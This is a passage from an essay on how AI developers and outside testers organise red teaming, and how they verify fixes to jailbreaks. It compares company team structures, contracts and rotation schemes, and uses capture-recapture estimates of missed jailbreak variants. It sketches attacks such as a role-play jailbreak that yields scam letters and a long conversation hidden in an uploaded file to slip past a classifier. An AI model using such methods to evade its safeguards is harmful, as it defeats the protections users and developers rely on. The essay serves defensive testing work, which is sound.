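Changing only the partner costs less, and the benefits are disputed. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory partner rotation in China, where they could see the corrections auditors required before the accounts were published. Researchers elsewhere usually can't see these. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year, which suggests that people check more carefully when they know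 a successor will soon see their work. Mara might spend an extra day on a retest if she knew someone else would attack the same fix next month.

The American results are mixed. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found that companies discovered and announced more errors in past accounts after a new partner arrived, although the frequency of new errors didn't change. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the regulator's data on a much larger group of companies. It found no decline in quality as partners stayed longer, and little sign of a benefit from replacing them. It also found signs that audit firms work to prevent disruption when a partner changes, which may be why quality didn't fall after a change either.

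Together, these studies support changing the person in charge rather than the firm. A new partner inherits the files and works with colleagues who know the client, while a new firm has to rebuild most of that knowledge. The red-team equivalent would be for one of Mara's colleagues to lead the next round using her records. But if a developer changes only the lead tester, the new one may share the firm's blind spots.

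## How developers and outside testers are organised

A developer that hires Mara's firm has probably had its own staff attack the assistant first, and may also give a government institute access or pay bounty hunters. To judge what each group remembers and how freely it can report a failed fix, we need to know who employs the testers, whom they report to, how long they stay with one line of models, who verifies fixes and who can block a release. Developers usually say who employs the testers, but seldom how long they stay or who verifies fixes.

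### One central team at Microsoft

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar brought together cybersecurity experts in 2018 to form Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft wants the team to provide a "one-stop-shop look at all the risks" of a system before customers get it. The company described the team as independent of the people who trained Phi-3, and in 2023 it committed to independent red teaming of all its high-risk AI systems before deployment. But it isn't public which executive the red team reports to, so outsiders can't judge whether that executive also has a launch date to meet.

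A central team can test successive versions of a model for years. In a column for SC Media, Siva Kumar says his team has tested every release of Phi and every flagship model on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Different people may have tested different releases, though. The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT. If each took two weeks, as the Phi-4 test did, two or three would have been under way at any time, and a manager would often have had to choose between waiting for Phi's previous testers and assigning whoever was free.

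For Phi-3, Microsoft's red team checked the fixes itself. Microsoft has not said publicly whether the team does the same for other products or has the power to stop a release.

### Specialists for each kind of risk at OpenAI

Since its reorganisation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI has divided its safety work by subject. The leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The previous head, Johannes Heidecke, left as OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

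A tester who works only on biological risk can get to know that area well over several releases. Constantin also gives a reason for placing risk specialists beside the engineers: a separate central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The drawback is that the specialists lose managerial independence, because they now share a vice president with the people who train the model they assess.

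Many jailbreaks also work in more than one subject. If Mara's role-play worked for malware and pathogens as well as scam letters, several groups of specialists might each find it and fix it only for their own area. Someone would have to keep a shared record, and OpenAI hasn't said who does.

OpenAI hasn't published how long its testers stay with one line of models, but their leaders have changed quickly. Dylan Scandinaro ran Preparedness for about five months before he moved to work on self-improving AI. Written lessons would help make up for such changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company investigates the root cause of a safety incident, but a retrospective to record the lessons is optional. NASA's independent verifiers, by contrast, record lessons at the end of every project.

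OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that when somebody reports a jailbreak, "we reproduce, mitigate and retest". It doesn't say whether the person who found the jailbreak takes part, or whether the person who retests a fix also built it.

OpenAI is more open about who can block a release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring. A tester who finds that a fix has failed can't stop the launch herself, so her influence on the decision depends largely on whether her result reaches the advisory group before it makes its recommendation.

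### Several teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic divides the work among several teams. Its Frontier Red Team publishes research on emerging dangers, and its Safeguards team works with outside experts to look for weaknesses in how models follow the usage policy, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. Anthropic also set up an alignment stress-testing team, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024, to attack its own alignment techniques and evaluations. That team therefore tested colleagues' conclusions as well as models.

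Anthropic has several teams, so it should be able to find a checker who neither discovered a flaw nor built the fix. There is no public information on whether one team retests fixes for another, or on the teams' reporting lines.

Staff also move between teams. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by transferring people from various teams. If the transfers account for the whole increase, about half of the group had a month or less of experience in this work at launch. The newcomers may have noticed things that the others had missed, but they had little time to learn why earlier safeguards had failed, and their former teams had to manage without them. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the newcomers attacked the safeguards and how many built them. Those who built them could no longer check them independently.

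Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy left deployment decisions to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The company updated the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining its decisions on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. Independent outsiders review these reports. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, which gives a tester a way to raise the problem if her manager ignores a failed retest.

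Google DeepMind places some of its testers outside the team that develops the model. According to Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, these testers give the developers only high-level findings and withhold the prompts, so that nobody can fit the model to the test. This keeps the prompts useful for future tests but makes repairs harder, because an engineer who hears only that the model is weak against role-play can't reproduce the conversation that exposed the weakness. If Google wants to check a fix by replaying that conversation, the testers have to either do it themselves or hand over the prompts.

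| Testers | Employer | Report to | Time with one line of models | Who verifies fixes | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI Red Team | Microsoft | Not public | Team: every Phi release. Individuals: not public | The red team for Phi-3; otherwise not public | Not the red team, as far as is public |
| OpenAI's specialists | OpenAI | Head of safety | Not public | OpenAI, but which staff is not public | Company leadership and a board committee |
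| Anthropic's teams | Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Anthropic, but which staff is not public | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy |
| Google DeepMind's separate testers | Google | Someone outside the model's development team; name not public | Not public | Not public | Others, who take the test results into account |

### Testers from outside

Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, places testers on a scale from a developer's own staff, who have the deepest access, to unaffiliated users, journalists and security researchers, who have the most independence. Government institutes and experts invited by the developer fall in between. He argues that developers need all of them, partly because about a billion people use these systems and internal teams probably can't cover every language fluently, so they may miss a jailbreak that works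 better in Tagalog, for example.

The government institutes offer the most continuity. UK AISI has tested successive models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI calls the institute's July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol "routine". After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised US government testers early access, computing power and technical staff to work alongside them. The staff should help the testers learn a new system quickly, but may also pass on the engineers' view of where it is weak.

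Members of expert networks test less regularly. When OpenAI invited applications to its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it said that not every member would work on each model and that some might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Someone who tests for five hours a year gains little familiarity with the system. Networks are therefore a good source of specialists with few ingrained habits, but they are poorly suited to retaining knowledge from earlier tests.

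Some invited experts assess what a model can do instead of testing its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, using a version trained to answer every request. They scored how much the model would help an expert and a novice. This kind of test produces no jailbreak, so there is no fix to verify. Other experts help to build fixes. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, it asked outside experts to comment on the changes, and those experts would be less independent if they later tested the classifier.

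Contracted firms can provide either continuity or fresh testers, depending on whether the developer rehires the same firm and whether the firm sends the same people. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely, so a developer may rehire a firm because it has few alternatives.

Bug bounties bring in the most new people, and a participant may submit one jailbreak and never return. Anthropic, which runs a bounty programme for Fable 5, has said it is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Without a bounty programme, Longpre says, people who find an AI flaw tend to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media. Many also lack the legal protection that researchers have when they report ordinary software flaws.

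| Testers | Employer | Report to | Time with one line of models | Who verifies fixes | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | The state | Government; they also send findings to the developer | Often several releases; individuals not public | Sometimes the institute | UK AISI cannot. CAISI's parent department used export controls in June 2026 |
| Expert networks | Usually a university or another employer | The developer's staff | Called on for particular releases | Not public | The developer |
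| Contracted firms | The firm | The firm's managers and the client | Depends on renewal; individuals usually not public | Varies; often not public | The developer |
| Bounty hunters | Themselves or an unrelated employer | The bounty programme | No commitment | The finder on some platforms; not public for Anthropic's Fable programme | The developer |

### Do the same groups return?

System cards and developers' announcements from 2025 and 2026 show that several outside organisations have tested more than one model from the same developer.

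| Outside group and developer | Tested in 2025 | Tested in 2026 | Did the group retest fixes to its own findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Yes in 2025. It could not verify the final GPT-5.5 safeguards. For GPT-5.6 it tested in several rounds, but results for individual fixes are not public |
| UK AISI, Anthropic | Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Fable 5 | It tested successive classifiers in 2025; results for individual fixes are not public |
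| CAISI, Anthropic | Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Fable 5 | It tested successive classifiers in 2025. In 2026 it tested the fix to Amazon's finding |
| Irregular, OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 | Not public |

Anthropic doesn't name the private organisations that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so outsiders can't tell whether those organisations had tested earlier models. Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both have a section on external testing. Including this section regularly makes it easier to compare who tested each model, if it names the testers.

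Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, published its GPT-5 assessment after OpenAI had reviewed it. Callahan (2026), in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, reports that Irregular later tested GPT-5.6 too. The same firm tested both models, but its testers may have changed in between, as they can at an institute. Microsoft's Phi reports, unusually, name individual red teamers, so readers can see who returned.

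Some returning groups also have no fixes to check. METR, for example, measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and its work on GPT-5 was mainly this kind of measurement. If METR uses the same method on the next model, the results stay comparable even if its staff have changed. But we can't infer from METR's return whether anybody retested last year's jailbreaks.

### Three findings and their fixes

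UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 shows that testers who return to check a fix also need a working copy of the final system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. The institute could have used the same requests as a baseline for a retest, but a configuration problem left it without a working copy to test.

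In the Fable 5 case, researchers at Amazon found the flaw. Amazon isn't a testing organisation, but it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. It helped Anthropic review the evidence and is helping to draft the severity scale for future jailbreaks. Since CAISI tested the new classifier, this could be a sensible division of labour, with the finder explaining the flaw and somebody else checking the fix. But it would work only if CAISI learned what Amazon's researchers knew about variants, and whether they discussed this isn't public.

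Developers can also retest old findings without the people who made them. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that regression tests on GPT-6 Astra covered all the jailbreaks from previous testing periods. OpenAI also began a new wave of attacks with its latest internal automated attackers, and delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. An outside tester's old attack could therefore remain useful even after her contract had ended. OpenAI doesn't say whether it asked any of the original finders to try variants, which would have tested the old fixes harder.

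### What contracts do to memory and candour

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, though individual contracts may differ. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. Under the published terms, an assessor's own work is OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor may use it only in work for OpenAI or in non-commercial research. OpenAI must approve any publication in writing first.

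If Mara's firm signed such a contract, she could use her notes when OpenAI hired the firm again. She couldn't use them for another developer, even if its assistant had the same weakness, unless OpenAI agreed or one of the contract's exceptions applied. The contract thus gives OpenAI a reason to rehire her. It also slows warnings about universal jailbreaks. Longpre wants finders to be able to send these warnings to every affected developer at the same time.

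Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. At four releases a year, eight new models would come out in that time. Mara could then discuss much of the finding in public, but it might no longer apply to any model in use.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review, so the process doesn't prevent independent publication. But readers can't see what an assessor removed, or left out in the first place because of an expected objection. The excerpts also make the contract terms confidential, so an assessor who felt constrained might not be free to explain why.

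Anthropic gives eligible outside evaluators access with "zero data retention", which means it doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI offers the same where a test needs it. This lets assessors keep their test questions from the developer, but it also means that only their organisation has a log of the attacks that failed, so the contract's terms on handing over records matter even more.

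### Short tests and the next contract

FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT Agent. Suppose a newcomer needs 15 hours to learn such a product and a returning tester needs three. In a 40-hour test, the newcomer would have 25 hours left for attacks and the returning tester would have 37, almost 50% more. In a 400-hour test, they would have 385 and 397 hours, a difference of about 3%. Developers who allow only a week for testing therefore have a strong reason to rehire the same people, even if those people have no new ideas.

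A short test also makes it harder for the tester who found a flaw to check the fix. If Mara reports the role-play jailbreak on Thursday and her contract ends on Friday, the engineers will probably finish the classifier after she has gone. The developer would have to pay for more of her time or verify the fix without her. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not oblige the company to call her back. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek help from outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve outside assessors.

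The prospect of another contract can affect what testers report. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This rule protects the fee for the current test, but not the chance of being hired for the next one. Suppose renewing a contract is worth $300,000 to a testing firm, and its manager believes that an unwelcome report would reduce the chance of renewal from 80% to 60%. The report would then cost the firm an average of $60,000 in future revenue. If the client valued hard tests, the same report would raise the chance of renewal. The published terms don't show whether a client values hard tests.

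Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but they do need access, which developers mostly grant voluntarily. UK AISI's experience is mildly encouraging, because OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 even after the institute had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards and its inability to verify the final version had become public.

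## Staffing plans that combine memory with a fresh check

A developer can combine Mara's knowledge of the flaw with a newcomer's fresh approach in at least four ways. The finder and an independent checker can test each fix in turn, a team can mix permanent and rotating members, two teams can swap findings, or an outside group can check only the severe findings.

### The finder first, then an independent checker

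Mara reproduces the flaw on the old version, replays her attack on the new one and tries variants. If she breaks the fix, it goes back to the engineers. Otherwise, an independent checker attacks it, and the developer closes the finding only when both have reported. Mara goes first because she can reject many bad fixes in an hour or two, which saves the checker from spending a day on them.

This takes two people's time and delays closure by perhaps two or three days. It can also fail if the checker assumes that a fix Mara has passed is sound, or if Mara skips the harder variants because she knows he will test after her. The last check is also the easiest to cut when a launch is close. A developer can guard against this by reserving the checker's hours before the fixes are ready and requiring both testers' signatures to close a severe finding.

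### What to tell the checker, and when

The checker should attack the fix once without Mara's notes, so that he doesn't just repeat her ideas, and once with them, so that he can build on her near misses.

For the first attempt, the checker gets the release candidate, the access a real user would have, a fixed number of hours and the outcome to look for, which is a letter that a fraudster could send without editing. He doesn't get Mara's conversation, her theory of the cause, the design of the classifier or her verdict on the fix. Someone else has to prepare this brief, because even a ticket titled "role-play jailbreak" would reveal the attack to him.

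Before he opens the notes, he writes down what he tried, what worked and how confident he is in the fix. He then gets Mara's full record and the classifier's design, and attacks again. Suppose he noticed on his first attempt that the classifier doesn't seem to read uploaded files. Mara wrote in her notes that the assistant loses track of the user's purpose in long conversations, so he puts a long conversation into a file, an attack neither of them would have thought of alone. He may add to his first results but not delete any, and he learns Mara's verdict only after recording his own.

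Forensic scientists call a similar procedure linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner, for example, documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) warns that when a second examiner knows the first one's result, whatever caused an error the first time can cause it again. It cites an April 2024 ruling in which an Oregon court barred prosecutors from saying that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner knew them beforehand.

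In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) describe the only study they know of that measured this effect in firearms work. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when he didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. For instance, if 5% of informed checks ended in disagreement, about 21% of blind ones would. The effect was stronger when the first examiner was more senior, which is a good reason to hide Mara's verdict from a junior checker. But the study used real cases in which nobody knew the right answer, so it doesn't show that the blind examiners were more accurate.

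Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues ran a fingerprint experiment in which the correct answers were known (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). They gave 72 examiners some of the same pairs of prints again after about seven months, without telling them the pairs were repeats. Examiners who had wrongly ruled out a match the first time made the same mistake again in 30% of cases, while a different examiner would have made it in about 19%. A new person was therefore a better check, though the original examiner still corrected most of the errors.

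Mara would probably correct fewer of her mistakes, because she returns to the flaw within days and remembers what she decided. Comparing two static images is also a much narrower task than inventing attacks. The experiment therefore supports using a second person, but it doesn't show how much a red team would gain.

### Estimating what both searches missed

The checker may spend much of his first attempt rediscovering what Mara already knows. That work is still useful, because the team can estimate from the overlap between the two separate searches how many variants both missed.

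Suppose one team finds 20 working variants and another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's variants. If the searches were independent, it probably found about half of all the variants, so its 15 imply a total of about 30. The general formula is *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *N* is the estimated total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found, and *m* is the number both found. The teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different variants, so about 5 remain.

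Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and count the marked ones in the next catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using it in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed.

With only two searchers, a corrected formula by the statistician Chapman is safer: *N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1. The correction hardly matters in this example, where it gives 29.5, but it matters more when the overlap is small. With no overlap, it still gives an answer, whereas the simple formula divides by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated code inspections and found that Chapman's version was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection. Using it also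 worked better than never reinspecting, which was the usual practice even though inspections found only 57% of defects on average.

The result is still rough. The simple formula would give about 10 variants still unfound if the two lists had shared 8 instead of 10, and 2 if they had shared 12.

Shared habits make the estimate too low. Suppose that 50 variants work, 30 using conversations and 20 using files, and that neither team thinks of files. One team finds 20 of the conversation variants and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The formula again gives a total of 30, with 5 unfound, but 25 actually remain. The teams overlap heavily because they searched the same part of the problem, but in the formula a heavy overlap implies that they have found nearly everything. This is the positive covariance from the overlap model of missed variants.

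Estimates from real inspections also tend to be too low. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared the estimates from several such formulas with the actual number of defects in requirements documents in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. The estimates were also rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. A red team with only two searches should treat its estimate as a minimum. Because the true number may be higher, an estimate of zero unfound variants is only a weak reason to close a finding, while an estimate of 20 is a strong reason to keep it open.

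Poor record-keeping has the opposite effect. In ecology, errors in reading an animal's DNA can create "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again, and *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that this makes a population look larger than it is. If two testers describe variants differently and so fail to match 3 of the 10 they both found, the estimated total rises from 30 to 43. Before they start, they should agree on what counts as the same variant, including whether a change of language makes a new one.

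Both searches must also cover the same version and look for the same outcome, and neither team may see the other's list until both have finished. So only the checker's first attempt can count towards the estimate.

### A permanent core with rotating members

A team can also bring in fresh testers without losing its memory all at once. Suppose two members of a six-person team are permanent and the other four serve for two years each, with one leaving and being replaced every six months. The team then always has one rotating member in their first six months and another in their last six. The permanent members look after the records, the regression suite and the contacts with engineers, and the rotating members lead the attacks on new fixes.

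If each newcomer arrives a month before the person they replace leaves, the overlap takes two person-months a year, or about 3% of the team's time. Newcomers also work more slowly at first. At four releases a year, a two-year term covers eight, which may be too many if familiarity sets in quickly. One-year terms would double the overlap to about 6% of the team's time.

The arrangement can fail if the permanent members teach every newcomer their own habits. Each newcomer could spend the first week attacking the product before reading any old findings, so the team gets at least one fresh look from each of them. The two permanent members might also leave together, so the rotating members need access to the records too.

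The CIA's Red Cell is an example of rotation, although its work is quite different from AI red teaming. The agency set it up two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to write analyses that challenge the conventional view. Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teams, described its staffing in *Red Team*, a 2016 Council on Foreign Relations conference call. The Red Cell had about 12 or 13 analysts from across the intelligence agencies, who stayed for two years on average and then returned to their normal jobs. A former member interviewed in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* served for three years.

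Zenko says "nobody should red team forever". In his view, a red team needs some understanding of the organisation it tests, but testers who know the defenders' problems too well become "captured" and stop seeing those problems differently from the defenders. At his book's launch in 2015, also hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the Red Cell was deliberately started without terrorism experts, because experts know a subject in detail but are the least likely to see other ways of framing it.

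As Zenko describes it, everybody in the Red Cell rotates, so it is an example of rotation without the permanent core that a red team would need to remember old flaws. Forgetting also matters less for the Red Cell, because it writes papers for policymakers and has no fixes to retest.

There is also little evidence that the rotation works. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, and Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, told Zenko that they had read every Red Cell paper they received because it made them think differently. This suggests that the papers were interesting, but it doesn't show that they were right or that two-year terms improved them. Zenko admits that the change in readers' thinking is often temporary. He also says that officials have grown used to the Red Cell thinking differently, so new members haven't kept its work surprising. There seems to be no published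 comparison of the Red Cell with a permanent team, or of a core-and-rotation team with either.

Rotation can also make people less candid. A retired general who ran a red team at Britain's Ministry of Defence told Zenko that its best member was an American undergraduate who stayed for four months. She told generals things that nobody else would, and Zenko thinks she would probably have held back if she had wanted a career there. The former Red Cell analyst told WORLD that such units quickly become unpopular with the experts they contradict and need a senior leader to protect them. An AI tester on loan from the safeguards team would soon return to colleagues whose classifier she had failed, so she shouldn't check fixes that her own team built.

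### Two teams that swap findings

A developer with two red teams can have each verify the fixes to the other's findings. Both teams first test the same release candidate without comparing notes, which lets the developer estimate how much their findings overlap without extra testing. When the fixes are ready, each team attacks the fixes to the other team's findings, first without that team's notes and then with them. The team that reported the findings answers questions only during the second attempt.

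The main drawback of swapping findings is that testers need time to learn about each other's work. If each finding takes four hours to learn, swapping 40 takes 160 hours, and swapping only the severe ones takes far less. Teams from rival firms also need contracts that let each team read the other's records.

The teams should work in different ways, for example with one specialising in long conversations and the other in automated search. If both learned their methods from the same people, swapping does not change which attacks are tried. The teams may also do quick, lenient checks, since each has its own launch work to finish and knows that the other will soon be judging a fix to one of its findings.

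A manager can test whether a team catches incomplete fixes by occasionally sending it one that is known to be faulty. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a Houston forensic laboratory that similarly slips test cases into its examiners' normal work. A team that approves the faulty fix needs more time or different methods.

### Outside checks for severe findings

Contractors and government institutes rarely have time to check every fix, so a developer may send them only the fixes for severe findings. The developer reserves the outside group's time before testing begins, and passes on each severe finding once its own staff have tried and failed to break the fix. The group needs a working copy of the final system, which UK AISI lacked for GPT-5.5. It should send its results to the engineers and the person who decides on the release at the same time.

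This adds fees, work to arrange access and probably some delay. Its main weakness is that it relies on the severity rating. A finding that the developer underrates gets no outside check, and a manager in a hurry can avoid a check by downgrading a finding. The outside group could also check a few of the lesser findings, picked at random. Suppose a release has 32 lesser findings, four of which are actually severe. A random pick of two has a 24% chance of including at least one of the four. With the same numbers at every release, the chance of picking at least one severe finding over four releases is 66%.

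The Houston laboratory also uses sampling. Its managers choose one firearms case a month for a second examiner to work on without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. Choosing fixes at random would be safer for a red team, because a manager might choose ones that are likely to pass.

### The hours for a team of six

In this example, a team of six testers has 40 findings per release, 8 of them severe. This table shows the assumed hours for one severe finding. It leaves out the test for needless refusals, which takes the same time whoever checks the fix.

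| Task | Finder only | Independent checker only | Finder, then independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up and reading the record | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reproducing the flaw and replaying the attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trying variants | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Attacking the fix | 6 | 6 | 10 (6 without the notes, 4 with them) |
| Writing up the results | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Hours per finding** | **13** | **19** | **22** |
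| **Hours for 8 severe findings** | **104** | **152** | **176** |

If the finders also check the other 32 fixes themselves, at three hours each, that adds 96 hours, for totals of 200, 248 and 272. If the team has two weeks between receiving the fixes and the launch, and each tester can spend 30 hours a week on retests, it has 360 hours. That is enough for the two-stage check on severe findings, but using that check for all 40 findings would take 880 hours.

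The two-stage check takes 72 hours more than the finder-only check. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more bad fixes it catches, and the invented rates from earlier allow a rough estimate. If 30% of fixes are incomplete, each release has an average of 2.4 incomplete fixes among its 8 severe ones. A finder who catches 90% of them would wrongly pass 0.24 per release, or about one every four releases. An independent checker who catches 50% would wrongly pass 1.2. If the two testers' misses were unrelated, using both would leave 0.12. The extra 72 hours would therefore stop 0.12 bad fixes per release, or one for every 600 extra hours.

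Spending that many hours is reasonable for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons but hard to justify for one that produces rude jokes. The figure falls to 200 hours if familiarity has reduced the finder's rate to 70%, and rises if the two testers tend to miss the same things. The independent-only check is the worst choice on these numbers, since it takes longer than the finder-only check and misses more. It still makes sense when the finder has left or helped to design the fix.

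### When the finder and the checker disagree

The most important rule is that one working attack outweighs any number of failed ones. If either Mara or the checker gets a complete scam letter and the other passes the fix, a third person repeats the attack. If it works under the agreed rule for success, the fix has failed, and the tester who passed it can't overrule that result.

Some disagreements are due only to chance. Suppose the same attack succeeds in 3 of Mara's 20 runs and in none of the checker's 20. If its true success rate is 7.5%, a set of 20 runs has a 21% chance of producing no successes. Before they argue, they should make sure their settings match and run the attack many more times.

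If the two testers disagree about whether an answer counts as harmful, someone else should judge the transcript without knowing who produced it or which side each tester took. Neither tester should change the definition of success at this point. If the definition turns out to be bad, the developer can change it for the next release.

The hardest case is when nobody has a working attack but one tester still thinks the fix is weak. Mara, for example, might say the classifier feels fragile. She can have a fixed amount of extra time, perhaps four hours, to turn that suspicion into an attack. If she can't, the person responsible for the release decides after reading both testers' written opinions. Her doubts stay in the record so a later tester knows where to look first.

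### Teams too small to separate the roles

Two testers can check the fixes to each other's findings. A developer with only one tester should have her check the fixes to her own findings rather than leave that to the engineers who built them.

A single tester can make her own check somewhat fresher. Before she sees the fix, she can write down at least five kinds of attack that she didn't use the first time, and start the retest with those. If the launch schedule allows, she can also come back to the fix a few weeks later. The fingerprint examiners corrected most of their mistakes on a second look, although theirs came seven months after the first.

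Someone from another department can spend a day attacking the fix without any notes. He may not be a skilled tester, but he might try something the original tester wouldn't. An automated attacker can also help, and is worth running more than once. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), AI models searched for software vulnerabilities in two separate runs, and an average run found only about 68% to 91% of what the same model found across both runs combined. But two runs of one model probably share many blind spots, so an estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities based on their overlap is likely to be too low.

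A small developer can also pay an outside tester to check the fixes for its one or two most dangerous findings. At the 19 hours per independent check assumed above, two findings would take one person about a week. For the rest, the developer should record that only the finder checked the fix, so that whoever approves the release doesn't think a second person confirmed it.
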